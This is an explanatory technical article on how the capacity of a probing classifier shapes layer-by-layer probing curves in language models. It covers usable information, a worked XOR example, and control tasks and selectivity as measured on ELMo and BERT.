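# How the choice of probe shapes layer-by-layer probing curves: probe capacity, control tasks, selectivity and description length

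## What a layer-by-layer probing curve measures

A probing curve is a graph of how well a small classifier, called a probe, predicts some property of a text from a neural network's internal state, with one point for each layer. The property might be whether a word is a noun or a verb, or whether a statement is true. Researchers draw these curves to find where in a language model a kind of information becomes available, and they often interpret the curve as a sequence of processing stages. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic method as training a classifier to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations.

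### Layers and activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This first vector is the token's embedding. It then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds that update to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write it out as a sum. In slightly shortened notation, the vector after layer ℓ is

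h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the embedding. Attn_k is the output of the attention block in layer k, which moves information between token positions, and MLP_k is the output of the feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step. The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations, which every probe takes as input.

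The vectors contain hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage and colleagues point out that because layers add to the total instead of overwriting it, whatever an early layer wrote stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. One might therefore expect a property that is readable at layer 5 to be readable at layer 25 too, so a fall in the curve needs an explanation.

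Much of the probing literature developed around two models from 2018, ELMo and BERT. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which uses an older design than the transformer. It has two layers of LSTM, a kind of network that processes a sentence one word at a time, and runs them in both directions. ELMo produces three vectors per token, one from the input layer and one from each LSTM layer, so its probing curve has at most three points. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the transformer of that name, which was trained to fill in masked words from the context on both sides. The smaller version has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the larger has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024.

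### Training one probe per layer

To get the curve's point for layer ℓ, a researcher runs the model on labeled text and stores each word's layer-ℓ vector with that word's label. The researcher then trains a probe on part of this data, and the probe's score on the rest is the point for that layer. Each layer gets a new probe, trained from scratch, while the model's own weights stay frozen. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) explains that training would otherwise rearrange the model's representations to suit the probing task, and the score would no longer describe the original model.

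When a model splits a word into several tokens, researchers have to choose a vector to represent the word. Li and Subramani (2025) use the last token's vector in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, a study of 25 models from BERT to the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B.

The simplest probe is linear. In the notation of Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, it is

softmax(Ah + b)

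where h is the activation vector, A is a matrix with one row of weights for each possible label, and b holds one constant per label. Each row multiplies the activations by its weights and adds them up to give its label a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the label with the highest probability is the prediction. If the property is a number instead of a category, the softmax drops out and the weighted sum itself is the prediction.

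An MLP probe (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) puts a hidden layer in between:

softmax(W2 ReLU(W1 h))

W1 computes a set of intermediate numbers, the hidden units. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and W2 computes the label scores from the result (constants omitted). The zeroing step lets the probe identify some labels that a weighted sum of the activations can't. Suppose a label applies when exactly one of two features is present. No weighted sum can single out that case, because a sum that increases with each feature is highest when both are present. Two hidden units can, if one is positive only when the first feature is present without the second, and the other only in the reverse case.

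The two probes also differ in size. An ELMo layer gives a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the standard English part-of-speech tagset has 45 tags, so a linear probe for tagging has about 46,000 weights. Hewitt and Liang's default MLP probe, with 1,000 hidden units, has over a million. MLP probes also vary widely in size between papers, and Li and Subramani's has 64 hidden units.

### The recurring tasks

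Work on probes often uses four tasks. The first is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe predicts the grammatical class of a word. In the phrase "stake in Dataproducts", the labels are noun, preposition and proper noun. The second is dependency edge prediction, in which the probe predicts a word's parent, the other word in the sentence that it depends on grammatically. In "she ate the soup", the parent of "soup" is "ate". The probe scores every word in the sentence as a candidate parent, so it needs two vectors at a time. The counterpart of the linear probe for this task is a bilinear probe, whose score for a pair of words is a weighted sum of products of their activations.

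Li and Subramani illustrate the other two tasks with the words *walk*, *walked*, *jump* and *jumped*. In the word identity task, the label is the lexeme, the dictionary word behind the form, so *walk* and *walked* share a label. In the inflection task, the label is the grammatical form, so *walked* and *jumped* share one.

All four tasks label word tokens, which are single occurrences of a word in running text. A word type is the distinct form behind those occurrences, so ten instances of "the" are ten tokens of one type. Word tokens are different from a model's tokens, which are the pieces into which it splits its input. For many words, the type alone is almost enough to determine the label. When Tenney and colleagues tested their probes on BERT's embeddings, before any layer had mixed in context, the probes predicted 89% of part-of-speech tags correctly. A part-of-speech curve therefore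 has little room to rise, and the differences between layers that researchers interpret are often a percentage point or less.

### How a curve becomes a story about stages

Peters and colleagues made an early and influential reading of this kind. A linear classifier tagged parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy from ELMo's first LSTM layer and 96.8% from its second. They also tested whether each layer could identify which dictionary sense a word carries in context. For this they used no linear classifier, instead matching each vector to the nearest average vector of a known sense, and the first layer scored 67.4 and the second 69.0. They concluded that the layers represent different types of information, with syntax lower and meaning higher. They called the tagging result a "direct test" of the representations, reasoning that a linear classifier adds only a little capacity of its own. In 2019,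 Tenney and colleagues went further and claimed that BERT's layers follow the order of a traditional language-processing pipeline.

Curves from current models have many more points, and they commonly rise, reach a peak or plateau, and then decline. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) shows this shape clearly in a vision-language-action model, a type of model that controls robots. The probe estimates how far the robot has got through its task. Its R², a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, is below zero in layers 0 to 4. It turns positive around layers 5 and 6, stays between about 0.33 and 0.39 through the middle and deep layers, and drops at the last one, layer 17. The paper describes the signal as broadly available and uses the curve mainly to choose a layer to probe, not to claim that the model computes its progress at layer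 5.

Curves for other properties have different shapes. Linear probes for whether a mathematics problem is solvable perform best at layer 16 in an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model and layer 18 in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, then level off or decline slightly, according to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026). In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), the probes sort questions into six levels of cognitive difficulty. Accuracy is above chance from the first layers because a question's vocabulary is a strong clue to its level. It
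 rises with depth and then levels off, which the paper interprets as a sign that deeper layers carry an estimate already made. Li and Subramani found that, in English, linear-probe accuracy for inflection stays near 0.9 to 1.0 at every depth, while accuracy for word identity starts between 0.8 and 1.0 and declines.

Each part of the usual shape, such as an early peak, has more than one explanation. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets its curves as showing that emotion-related concepts are unformed in the early layers, form in the middle layers and are complete in the later ones, but the curves for some of these concepts also peak very early. Probes trained on those early layers did badly when applied to later ones, and the paper infers that they had probably learned surface cues such as sentence length. That is plausible, but a probe can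 also fail to transfer because later layers represent the same property along different directions.

A decline in the curve is just as hard to interpret. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an experiment by Bürger and colleagues (2024) in which a classifier using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Later layers were less predictive. The essay concludes that the model determines truth in its early to middle layers, and that the information is then either lost or no longer linearly separable. A curve drawn with linear probes cannot show which of these happened.

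A probing curve can rise even when later layers hold no new information about the property being probed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, start from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that if Z is computed from Y alone, and Y from X, then Z cannot hold more information about X than Y does. Whether a photograph of the savannah contains a lion is at most one bit of information, and that bit is already in the pixels. The layers of an image classifier put it into a form that a linear classifier can use. In a language model, however, a probe usually gets one token's vector, and attention can add information from other tokens to that vector. A rising curve may therefore reflect new context, a more convenient arrangement of information that was already there, or both.

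Whatever the shape of the curve, the model may not use a property that a probe can read. Barez and colleagues note that a layer can carry leftover information that no later computation uses.

### Thermometers and craftspeople

Alain and Bengio, who worked with image classifiers, suggested thinking of probes as thermometers placed at many points in a network at once. The comparison is partly apt. No training signal flowed from their probes back into the network, so the probes did not affect it. Training a linear probe in the standard way is also a convex problem with no false minima, so the reading does not depend on a lucky training run. In the image classifier ResNet-50, probe error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block, with almost no increases along the way. Alain and Bengio considered probes with hidden layers but judged them premature, partly because training them would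 no longer be a convex problem.

Some of their own results complicate the comparison with a thermometer, however. They put probes on a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the error still fell from 8% to 2% as the signal passed through its random layers. So a curve can improve with depth even when the network has learned nothing. In Inception v3, another classifier, some layers had more than 400,000 features, so they gave each probe 1,000 features picked at random to keep the probes manageable. They acknowledged that this favoured layers with only 4,000 features. They also warned that a probe with too many inputs might overfit, which would make its measurements meaningless.

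In 2019, Hewitt and Liang suggested that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe's own capacity as well as on the activations it is trained on. In dependency edge prediction from the same layer of ELMo, a bilinear probe found the right parent for 89.0% of words, an MLP probe with one hidden layer for 92.3%, and one with two hidden layers for 93.9%. To gauge how much a probe can do by itself, they proposed control tasks, in which the labels are random.

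Hewitt (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post on the same work, compares probing to training a neural network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, which nobody takes as evidence that the camera has learned to recognise objects. Similarly, if a layer's activations preserve the whole sentence, a strong enough probe can recover from them anything that could be worked out from the sentence itself. Hewitt writes that a good probing score supports the claim that the activations have features that predict the property, are accessible to a particular family of functions trained in a particular way on a particular dataset, carry over to unseen examples, and do better than some baseline. Most of those conditions concern the probe and its training.

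*How Much is Left?* (2026) trains linear probes on each layer of Qwen3-4B to predict how many tokens of its answer remain. The error drops mostly in the middle third of the network and levels off around 80 tokens in the upper third. An earlier study had found layers 8 to 15 the most informative. The paper treats the most informative layer as dependent on the setup, rather than declaring either result the true location, and notes that its own sweep covers one model and one kind of probe. That dependence might be slight or large enough to move a peak by ten layers, and whether a claim about stages holds depends on its size. Interpreting a curve that turns up at layer 5 or peaks at layer 16 therefore requires knowing how much of its shape comes from the model and how much from the probe.

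## Why a more powerful probe flattens the curve

A layer's activations set an upper limit on how well any probe can predict a label from them, and in a transformer this limit hardly changes with depth. A more powerful probe gets closer to the limit. Accuracy usually has the most room to improve at layers where a weak probe does badly, so the differences in accuracy between layers tend to shrink.

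### What an unlimited probe would find

Suppose a linear probe predicts a property with 95% accuracy from layer 25 of a model but only 70% from layer 5. A larger probe on layer 5 could match the higher score by running a copy of layers 6 to 25 and then applying the linear probe from layer 25. A probe of unlimited size can therefore always do at least as well at an early layer as at a late one.

The data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio applied to image classifiers, makes the same point for every possible probe. It concerns mutual information, the amount that one quantity X reveals about another, Y:

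I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. A label with two equally likely values has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Let R_ℓ stand for all the vectors at layer ℓ, one per token. A transformer computes each layer from the one before, so for any label Y of the text

I(text; Y) ≥ I(R_1; Y) ≥ I(R_2; Y) ≥ …

A probe that could learn any function, had unlimited training data and took the whole layer as input would therefore produce a flat or falling curve.

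An ideal probe's accuracy would fall from one layer to the next only if the layers lost information, and they seem to lose very little. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that BERT gives every word in every sentence a different vector, since there are only countably many sentences and a continuous space of vectors. If so, the sentence can be recovered from its vectors, which therefore contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence does. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a similar result for decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right design behind most current language models. After random initialisation and ordinary training, different prompts produce different vectors at the last token with probability one. They also compared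 the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical at any layer they checked in models including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. Their algorithm for reconstructing a prompt from one layer's vectors recovered every token in tests on the smallest GPT-2.

Hewitt and Liang noted that a strong enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a lossless encoding, meaning one from which the input can be recovered. If every layer is lossless, a probe with unlimited capacity and data therefore has a flat curve. A rise in a real probe's curve from one layer to the next then means the information has become easier for that probe to use.

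A probe that takes only one token's vector can still gain information as attention brings in context, so even an unlimited probe could improve between the embedding and the first layer. Its accuracy would then stay level, possibly well below 100%, because in a left-to-right model the vector at a position depends only on the text up to that position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes. In Pimentel and colleagues' example, "love is blind", only the context shows that "love" is a noun. A left-to-right model computes the vector for "love" before processing "is blind", so no probe on that vector can use those words.

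A layer can preserve all the information in a prompt without making it easy for a probe to use. In Llama 3.1 8B, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the two closest prompts were 0.001 apart at layer 1, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. The information that separates such prompts is already present at layer 1, but a probe there would have to detect much smaller differences than a probe on a later layer.

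### Usable information

Mutual information cannot measure this kind of difference between layers. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example in *Conditional probing*. If every possible sentence were assigned its own integer, that integer would have the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's vectors do, but it would be close to useless as input to a probe. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a formal definition of how easily a probe can extract information.

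Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed a candidate a few months earlier. Their measure, V-information or usable information, depends on a set V of permitted predictors. In probing, V is the probe family, such as all linear probes. The definition has three parts:

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log2 f[x](y) that any probe f in V can reach

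H_V(Y) = the same, for probes in V that ignore X

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label y, given activations x. The penalty −log2 f[x](y) is 0 bits if that probability is 1, 1 bit if it is one half, and more if it is lower. This is the cross-entropy loss that most probes minimise in training, expressed in bits. Usable information is how much lower the average penalty of the best probe in the family is with the activations than without them, in bits per example.

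To estimate usable information for a layer, a researcher trains a probe as usual and subtracts its loss on unseen examples from the loss of always predicting the overall label frequencies. *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024) replaced accuracy with this measure in a layer-by-layer study using linear probes. Xu and colleagues also show that for linear regression with a fixed amount of noise, usable information is R² multiplied by the variance of the target, so an R² curve from linear regression shows usable information in different units.

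If the family V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information and can never rise with depth, but it can rise if V is smaller. Xu and colleagues compare an encrypted message with its plain text. A reader with unlimited computing power could learn the same things from both, but decryption creates usable information for a realistic reader. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the data processing inequality because processing adds no information about the label and only makes the existing information more usable. Similarly, a transformer layer can make information more usable to a linear probe.

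With unlimited data, if every probe in V also belongs to a larger family U, the best probe in U is at least as good as the best in V, so H_U(Y|X) ≤ H_V(Y|X). For softmax probes with a constant term per label, H_U(Y) = H_V(Y), because the best probe that ignores its input predicts the label frequencies in either family. Since I_V = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X), it follows that I_U ≥ I_V at every layer for these probes. For other probes, H_U(Y) might be lower than H_V(Y), and I_U could then be smaller than I_V.

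As the probe family grows, the curve therefore rises or stays the same at every layer, and its upper limit is the mutual information. At the other extreme, a family of probes that all ignore their input scores zero at every layer, so its curve is also flat. Stages appear in the curve only for probe families between these extremes.

### A worked example with XOR

Let a and b be independent features, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The label y is a XOR b, which is 1 when the features differ and 0 when they match. Layer 1 of an imaginary model stores a and b. Layer 2 stores a, b and their product, ab.

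| a | b | ab | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

With two labels, a linear softmax probe reduces to logistic regression. It computes z = w1·a + w2·b + c and assigns probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to y = 1. Its loss is log2(1 + e^(−z)) when y is 1 and log2(1 + e^z) when y is 0.

At layer 1, the two rows with y = 1 give z the values c + (w1 − w2) and c − (w1 − w2). The two rows with y = 0 give c + (w1 + w2) and c − (w1 + w2). Each pair averages to c. Both loss functions are convex (they curve upwards), so spreading z out on either side of c costs at least as much as leaving it at c. The average loss is therefore never less than

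½ log2(1 + e^(−c)) + ½ log2(1 + e^c)

This expression has its minimum, 1 bit, at c = 0. The best linear probe has all its weights at zero and gives each label a probability of one half. Since H_V(Y) is also 1 bit, the usable information at layer 1 is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

At layer 2 the probe can put a weight of −k on ab and zero on everything else. Then z is k when y is 1 and −k when y is 0, and the loss is log2(1 + e^(−k)) in every row. The loss is 0.45 bits for k = 1 and 0.01 bits for k = 5, and it approaches zero as k grows, so the usable information is 1 bit. A linear probing curve therefore jumps from 0 to 1 bit at layer 2, and a researcher could easily conclude that the model computes XOR there.

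An MLP probe can use two hidden units, ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a). When the features match, both units are 0. When they differ, one unit is 2 and the other is 0. The probe adds the units, subtracts 1 and multiplies by k, which gives the same values of z that the linear probe needed the product ab to produce. It extracts 1 bit from layer 1 and 1 bit from layer 2, where it can ignore ab, so its curve is flat and no longer shows the boundary. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear way can have high total information but low usable information.

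The linear probe can look better by accuracy than by loss, because some linear rules get three of the four rows right at layer 1. For example, predicting y = 1 whenever at least one feature is +1 fails only in the first row. In the online discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, one participant reported probes on real models that predicted each of two features with over 90% accuracy and their XOR with up to 75%, depending on the layer. Another pointed out that a probe can reach about 75% by computing OR. A score of 75% is therefore weak evidence that a layer represents the XOR.

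With more features, a stronger probe can make the jump in accuracy appear at an earlier layer without flattening the curve. Suppose the label depends on the product abc of three such features. Layer 1 stores a, b and c, layer 2 adds ab, and layer 3 adds abc. A linear probe extracts nothing about the label until layer 3. A linear probe that also receives the product of every pair of activations succeeds at layer 2, where it can multiply ab by c. A suitable MLP succeeds at layer 1. The three probes would therefore place the same stage at different layers.

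In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small four-layer models to track how deeply brackets are nested in a sequence. One was a Mamba model, an alternative to the transformer that updates a running state. In its first layer, an MLP probe beat a linear probe by about 6 percentage points. One layer later, both were above 99.9%. Jiang interprets this as a partly nonlinear encoding that becomes linear in deeper layers. The linear probe's curve rises more steeply than the MLP's because only the linear probe needed that change.

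### Why measured curves do not become completely flat

Real MLP probes have limited capacity. The probe that would guarantee equal scores at layers 5 and 25 contains twenty transformer layers, while Li and Subramani's MLP has 64 hidden units. A limited probe can still undo some of the difference between layers. In Hewitt and Liang's results for dependency edges, ELMo's first layer scores 5.2 points higher than its second with a bilinear probe and 3.0 points higher with an MLP. In other cases, the curve moves up but keeps its shape. The MLP probes in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gained a steady 7 points or so across layers on one task. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that, with both kinds of probe, accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose until layer 20 and then fell.

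Limited data can even make the larger family score worse. The guarantee that a larger family does at least as well assumes that training finds the best probe in it, and with few examples training may find one that has memorised noise. Xu and colleagues bound the error of an estimate from N examples. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the usable information measured on those examples differs from the true value by at most

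4·C_N + 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

C_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well it can fit random noise on N examples, and B is a bound on the size of the log-probabilities. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N, but C_N is larger for a richer family. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), which probes for misconceptions using 565 examples, an MLP scored below a linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. The differences in F1 score were at most 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper interprets this as a sign that the information is linearly accessible, but acknowledges that a larger probe might overfit such a small dataset.

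Estimates from finite data can also appear to break the data processing inequality. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with those of fastText, which gives each word type one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's vectors hold at least as much information about a word's part of speech as fastText's, because the word can be worked out from them. But for Turkish, the best probe they found left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. They attribute such results to the difficulty of learning the right function from a limited training set. A probing curve can dip for the same reason, if a probe needs more examples to learn to extract the information from one layer than from another.

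Linear probes can overfit too. One experiment in the XOR discussion used vectors of 5,120 numbers from LLaMA-2-13B and trained on 2,400 statements. A linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels, including random ones. Judging a linear probe's capacity therefore requires knowing the size of the vectors and of the training set.

Ceiling effects flatten the curve for a different reason. If a weak probe already scores 97% at several layers, a stronger one has at most 3 points to add, and the differences between layers may be smaller than the variation between training runs. Jiang notes that where a probe reaches its maximum at several layers, the "best layer" is a choice among ties. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests estimating the ceiling directly, by training predictors on the model's full input. Garg also estimates a floor, the score that a chosen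 set of simple inputs already allows, and reports

(probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In a test on small transformers that combine the results of several studies into one estimate, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on new data. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's share of the range between floor and ceiling rose from 78% to 82%. The score fell because the data were less informative, not because the representation was worse. Expressing scores as a share of this range doesn't change the shape of a single curve, where every layer has the same floor and ceiling, but it does show whether a two-point gap between layers is a large or small part of the range.

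### The settings that determine capacity

Hewitt and Liang varied most of the usual settings one at a time. The values in the table are those for their part-of-speech probes.

| Setting | Effect on the probe | Values Hewitt and Liang tried |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Hidden layers allow nonlinear combinations of activations | None, one or two hidden layers |
| Width | More hidden units allow more combinations | 2 to 1,000 units |
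| Rank | A linear probe of rank r first reduces the activations to r numbers | 2 to 45 (the maximum for 45 tags) |
| Weight decay | A penalty on large weights favours features that need only small ones | 0 to 10 |
| Dropout | Random zeroing of inputs and hidden units during training discourages reliance on any one of them | 0 to 0.8 |
| Training examples | More examples let the probe learn more detailed rules | 400 to 39,832 sentences |
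| Training steps | Stopping early leaves the probe closer to its starting point | 1,500 to 100,000 |
| Access to context | More vectors per prediction give the probe more of the text | One vector per word |

Some of these constraints barely reduce accuracy. A linear probe of rank 10 has about 11,000 weights instead of 46,000, but on ELMo's first layer it tagged 97.0% of words correctly, compared with 97.2% for the unconstrained probe.

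Weight decay can affect some layers more than others. In the XOR example, suppose layer 2 stored the product as 0.1·ab instead of ab. The information would be unchanged, but the probe would need a weight ten times as large to reach the same loss, and weight decay would penalise that larger weight. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found a related effect in a toy model, where XOR was linearly decodable but required much larger weights than the original features. Researchers often rescale each activation to a standard range before training, which removes simple differences of scale, but the strength of the penalty still matters. When Jiang tested a much stronger penalty on rescaled activations, one layer's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 41.8%.

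With more examples, a researcher can detect smaller differences between probes or layers. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for estimating from a small pilot study how many more examples are needed to tell two probing configurations apart.

Access to context is easy to overlook because it comes from the choice of input, not the design of the probe. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues gave their linear probe one word's vector for part of speech and the average of all the words' vectors for sentiment. Even at the embedding layer, that average contains some information about every word, so the early part of the curve means something different for the two tasks. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) built a probe with the same structure as one of the model's attention heads, which can combine information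 from all positions. They found it could extract most of a sentence's syntax tree from BERT and two similar models.

Preprocessing can limit what a probe receives in the same way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* joins the vectors of three tokens into a single vector of 10,752 numbers, then keeps only the 128 directions along which the data vary most. At layer 22, these directions account for 52.7% of the variance. Neither the linear probe nor the MLP can recover information that a layer encodes only in the discarded directions, whatever the probe's capacity.

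## Control tasks and selectivity

A probe's score depends on both the probe and the layer, and a researcher can't tell from the probe's settings how much each contributes. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure part of the probe's contribution. In a control task, the researcher trains the same kind of probe on the same activations, but with random labels that the language model had no chance to learn. A probe that predicts the random labels well must have memorised them during its own training, so it could have memorised many of the real labels too.

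### Word identity as a shortcut

A probe can memorise which label goes with which word. In the blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt imagines a language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a model that represents each word with one of two symbols, M or N. The symbols do not distinguish R from S, so a probe that receives only the symbols cannot either. But real activations usually contain information about which word they represent. A probe that can extract this information could learn from its training labels that one word is an R and another an S. It would then score well, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model distinguishes R from S. Hewitt calls this the probe confounder problem.

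The shortcut works well for English parts of speech. A baseline that assigns each word its most frequent tag in the training data reaches 92.34% accuracy on Wall Street Journal text, compared with about 97% for most tagging algorithms, according to lecture slides by Tsvetkov (2022).

### Random labels for word types

To build a control task, a researcher draws one random label C(v) for each word type v and gives it to every token of that type, whatever the context. A sentence of T words, x_1 to x_T, then has the labels

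C(x_1), C(x_2), …, C(x_T)

The control task uses the same set of labels as the real task. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang number the labels from 1 to 45. They draw the control labels in proportion to the frequencies of the real tags, so the two distributions are similar. In their example, the labels for "The cat ran quickly." are 10, 37, 10, 15 and 3, counting the full stop as a word. The labels for "The dog ran after!" are 10, 15, 10, 42 and 42. "The" and "ran" keep the label 10 in both sentences, and "dog" shares a label by chance with "quickly" rather than with the other noun, "cat".

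Dependency edges need a different scheme because the label is the position of a word's parent, and sentences differ in length. Each word type gets one of three rules, with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first token of the sentence, or to the last. In "The Ways and Means Committee will hold a hearing on the bill next Tuesday.", the real parent of both "Committee" and "hearing" is "hold", but in the control task "Committee" attaches to itself and "hearing" to the final full stop. This control tests slightly more than word identity, because two of the rules also require the probe to find the first or last position.

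Earlier work on the capacity of neural networks gave every training example its own random label. A network can fit such labels but can do no better than chance on new examples. Hewitt and Liang instead assign a random label to each word type, so the labels a probe memorises in training still apply in new sentences, and its control accuracy on unseen text can be high.

The limit on control accuracy comes from words that appear only in the test data. If u is the share of test tokens whose type never occurs in training, and p is the accuracy of guessing on those tokens, the highest accuracy a probe can expect is

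1 − u(1 − p)

Pimentel and colleagues point out that a simple look-up table reaches this ceiling. The table returns the label a word had in training or, for a new word, the most common label overall. In tests of Brants's tagger *TnT* (2000) on the Penn Treebank, the corpus of Wall Street Journal text that Hewitt and Liang used, 2.9% of tokens were unknown. If guessing were right for 15% of unknown tokens, the ceiling would be roughly 1 − 0.029 × 0.85, or about 97.5%. No look-up table of words could solve the real task this way, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is unlike natural language because it removes this ambiguity.

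If no test word occurs in training, the ceiling falls to the accuracy of guessing and the control is no longer useful. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, leaves out control tasks partly for this reason. Its training and test words do not overlap, so memorising the training words does not help a probe on the test. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues did run controls on data of this kind in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026). They trained linear probes on two Pythia language models to predict statistics of short word-piece sequences, with different sequences in the training and test sets. The control probes had a negative R², meaning they did worse than always guessing the average, so subtracting it made the corrected score higher than the original.

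### Selectivity on ELMo

The corrected score is called selectivity:

selectivity = real-task accuracy − control accuracy

Both accuracies come from the same kind of probe with the same settings, on the same layer. A probe with high selectivity does well on the real task and badly on the random one. Li and Subramani still used this definition in 2025, computing selectivity separately for each layer of their models.

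Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity on ELMo's first LSTM layer. The default settings in the table are 1,000 hidden units for the MLPs, no limit on rank for the others, and no dropout or weight decay. Hewitt and Liang picked the tuned settings by hand to combine high accuracy with high selectivity. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Task | Probe | Setting | Real | Control | Selectivity |
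|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | | Dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| | | Tuned: rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| | MLP, one hidden layer | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | | Dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| | | Tuned: 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | Default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| | | Dropout 0.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
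| | | Tuned: weight decay 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| | MLP, one hidden layer | Default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| | | Dropout 0.4 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| | | Tuned: weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| | MLP, two hidden layers | Default | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| | | Dropout 0.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| | | Tuned: 50 hidden units | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

(The text of the paper gives 16.7 as the default selectivity of the bilinear probe, but its results table shows that this is the figure with dropout.)

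For part of speech, replacing the linear probe with an MLP adds 0.1 points of real accuracy and 21.6 points of control accuracy. The MLP's control accuracy of 92.8% is not far below the rough ceiling of 97.5%, so it has memorised the labels almost as well as a look-up table could. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the MLP's small gain on the real task may come from its extra capacity rather than from anything in ELMo. The linear probe also reached 71.2% on the control task's arbitrary labels, even though researchers often choose linear probes because they seem too simple to learn much by themselves.

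On dependency edges, the default MLP has negative selectivity because it predicts the random attachments slightly better than the real ones. Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity at every stage of training they checked, both for the distance between a word and its parent and for the word's depth in the syntax tree. They explain that a linear probe can easily read a word's identity from the activations, which is all it needs for the control task, while the real labels depend more on context. Selectivity for both properties still rose steadily as the models trained. A negative value therefore means that the random labels were easier to learn than the real ones, not that the layer contains no information about the property.

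### What makes a probe more selective

Reducing the part-of-speech MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. This is probably because the real tags follow patterns shared by many words, which 10 hidden units can represent. The random labels have no such patterns, so the probe must learn to separate individual words.

Training on less data also raised selectivity for part of speech. Hewitt and Liang had expected this because they thought learning a general rule takes fewer examples than memorising a vocabulary. However, some of the gain comes from how they built the control task, because a smaller training set contains fewer word types, which lowers the highest control accuracy that even a perfect memoriser can reach. On dependency edges, cutting the data also significantly reduced accuracy on the real task.

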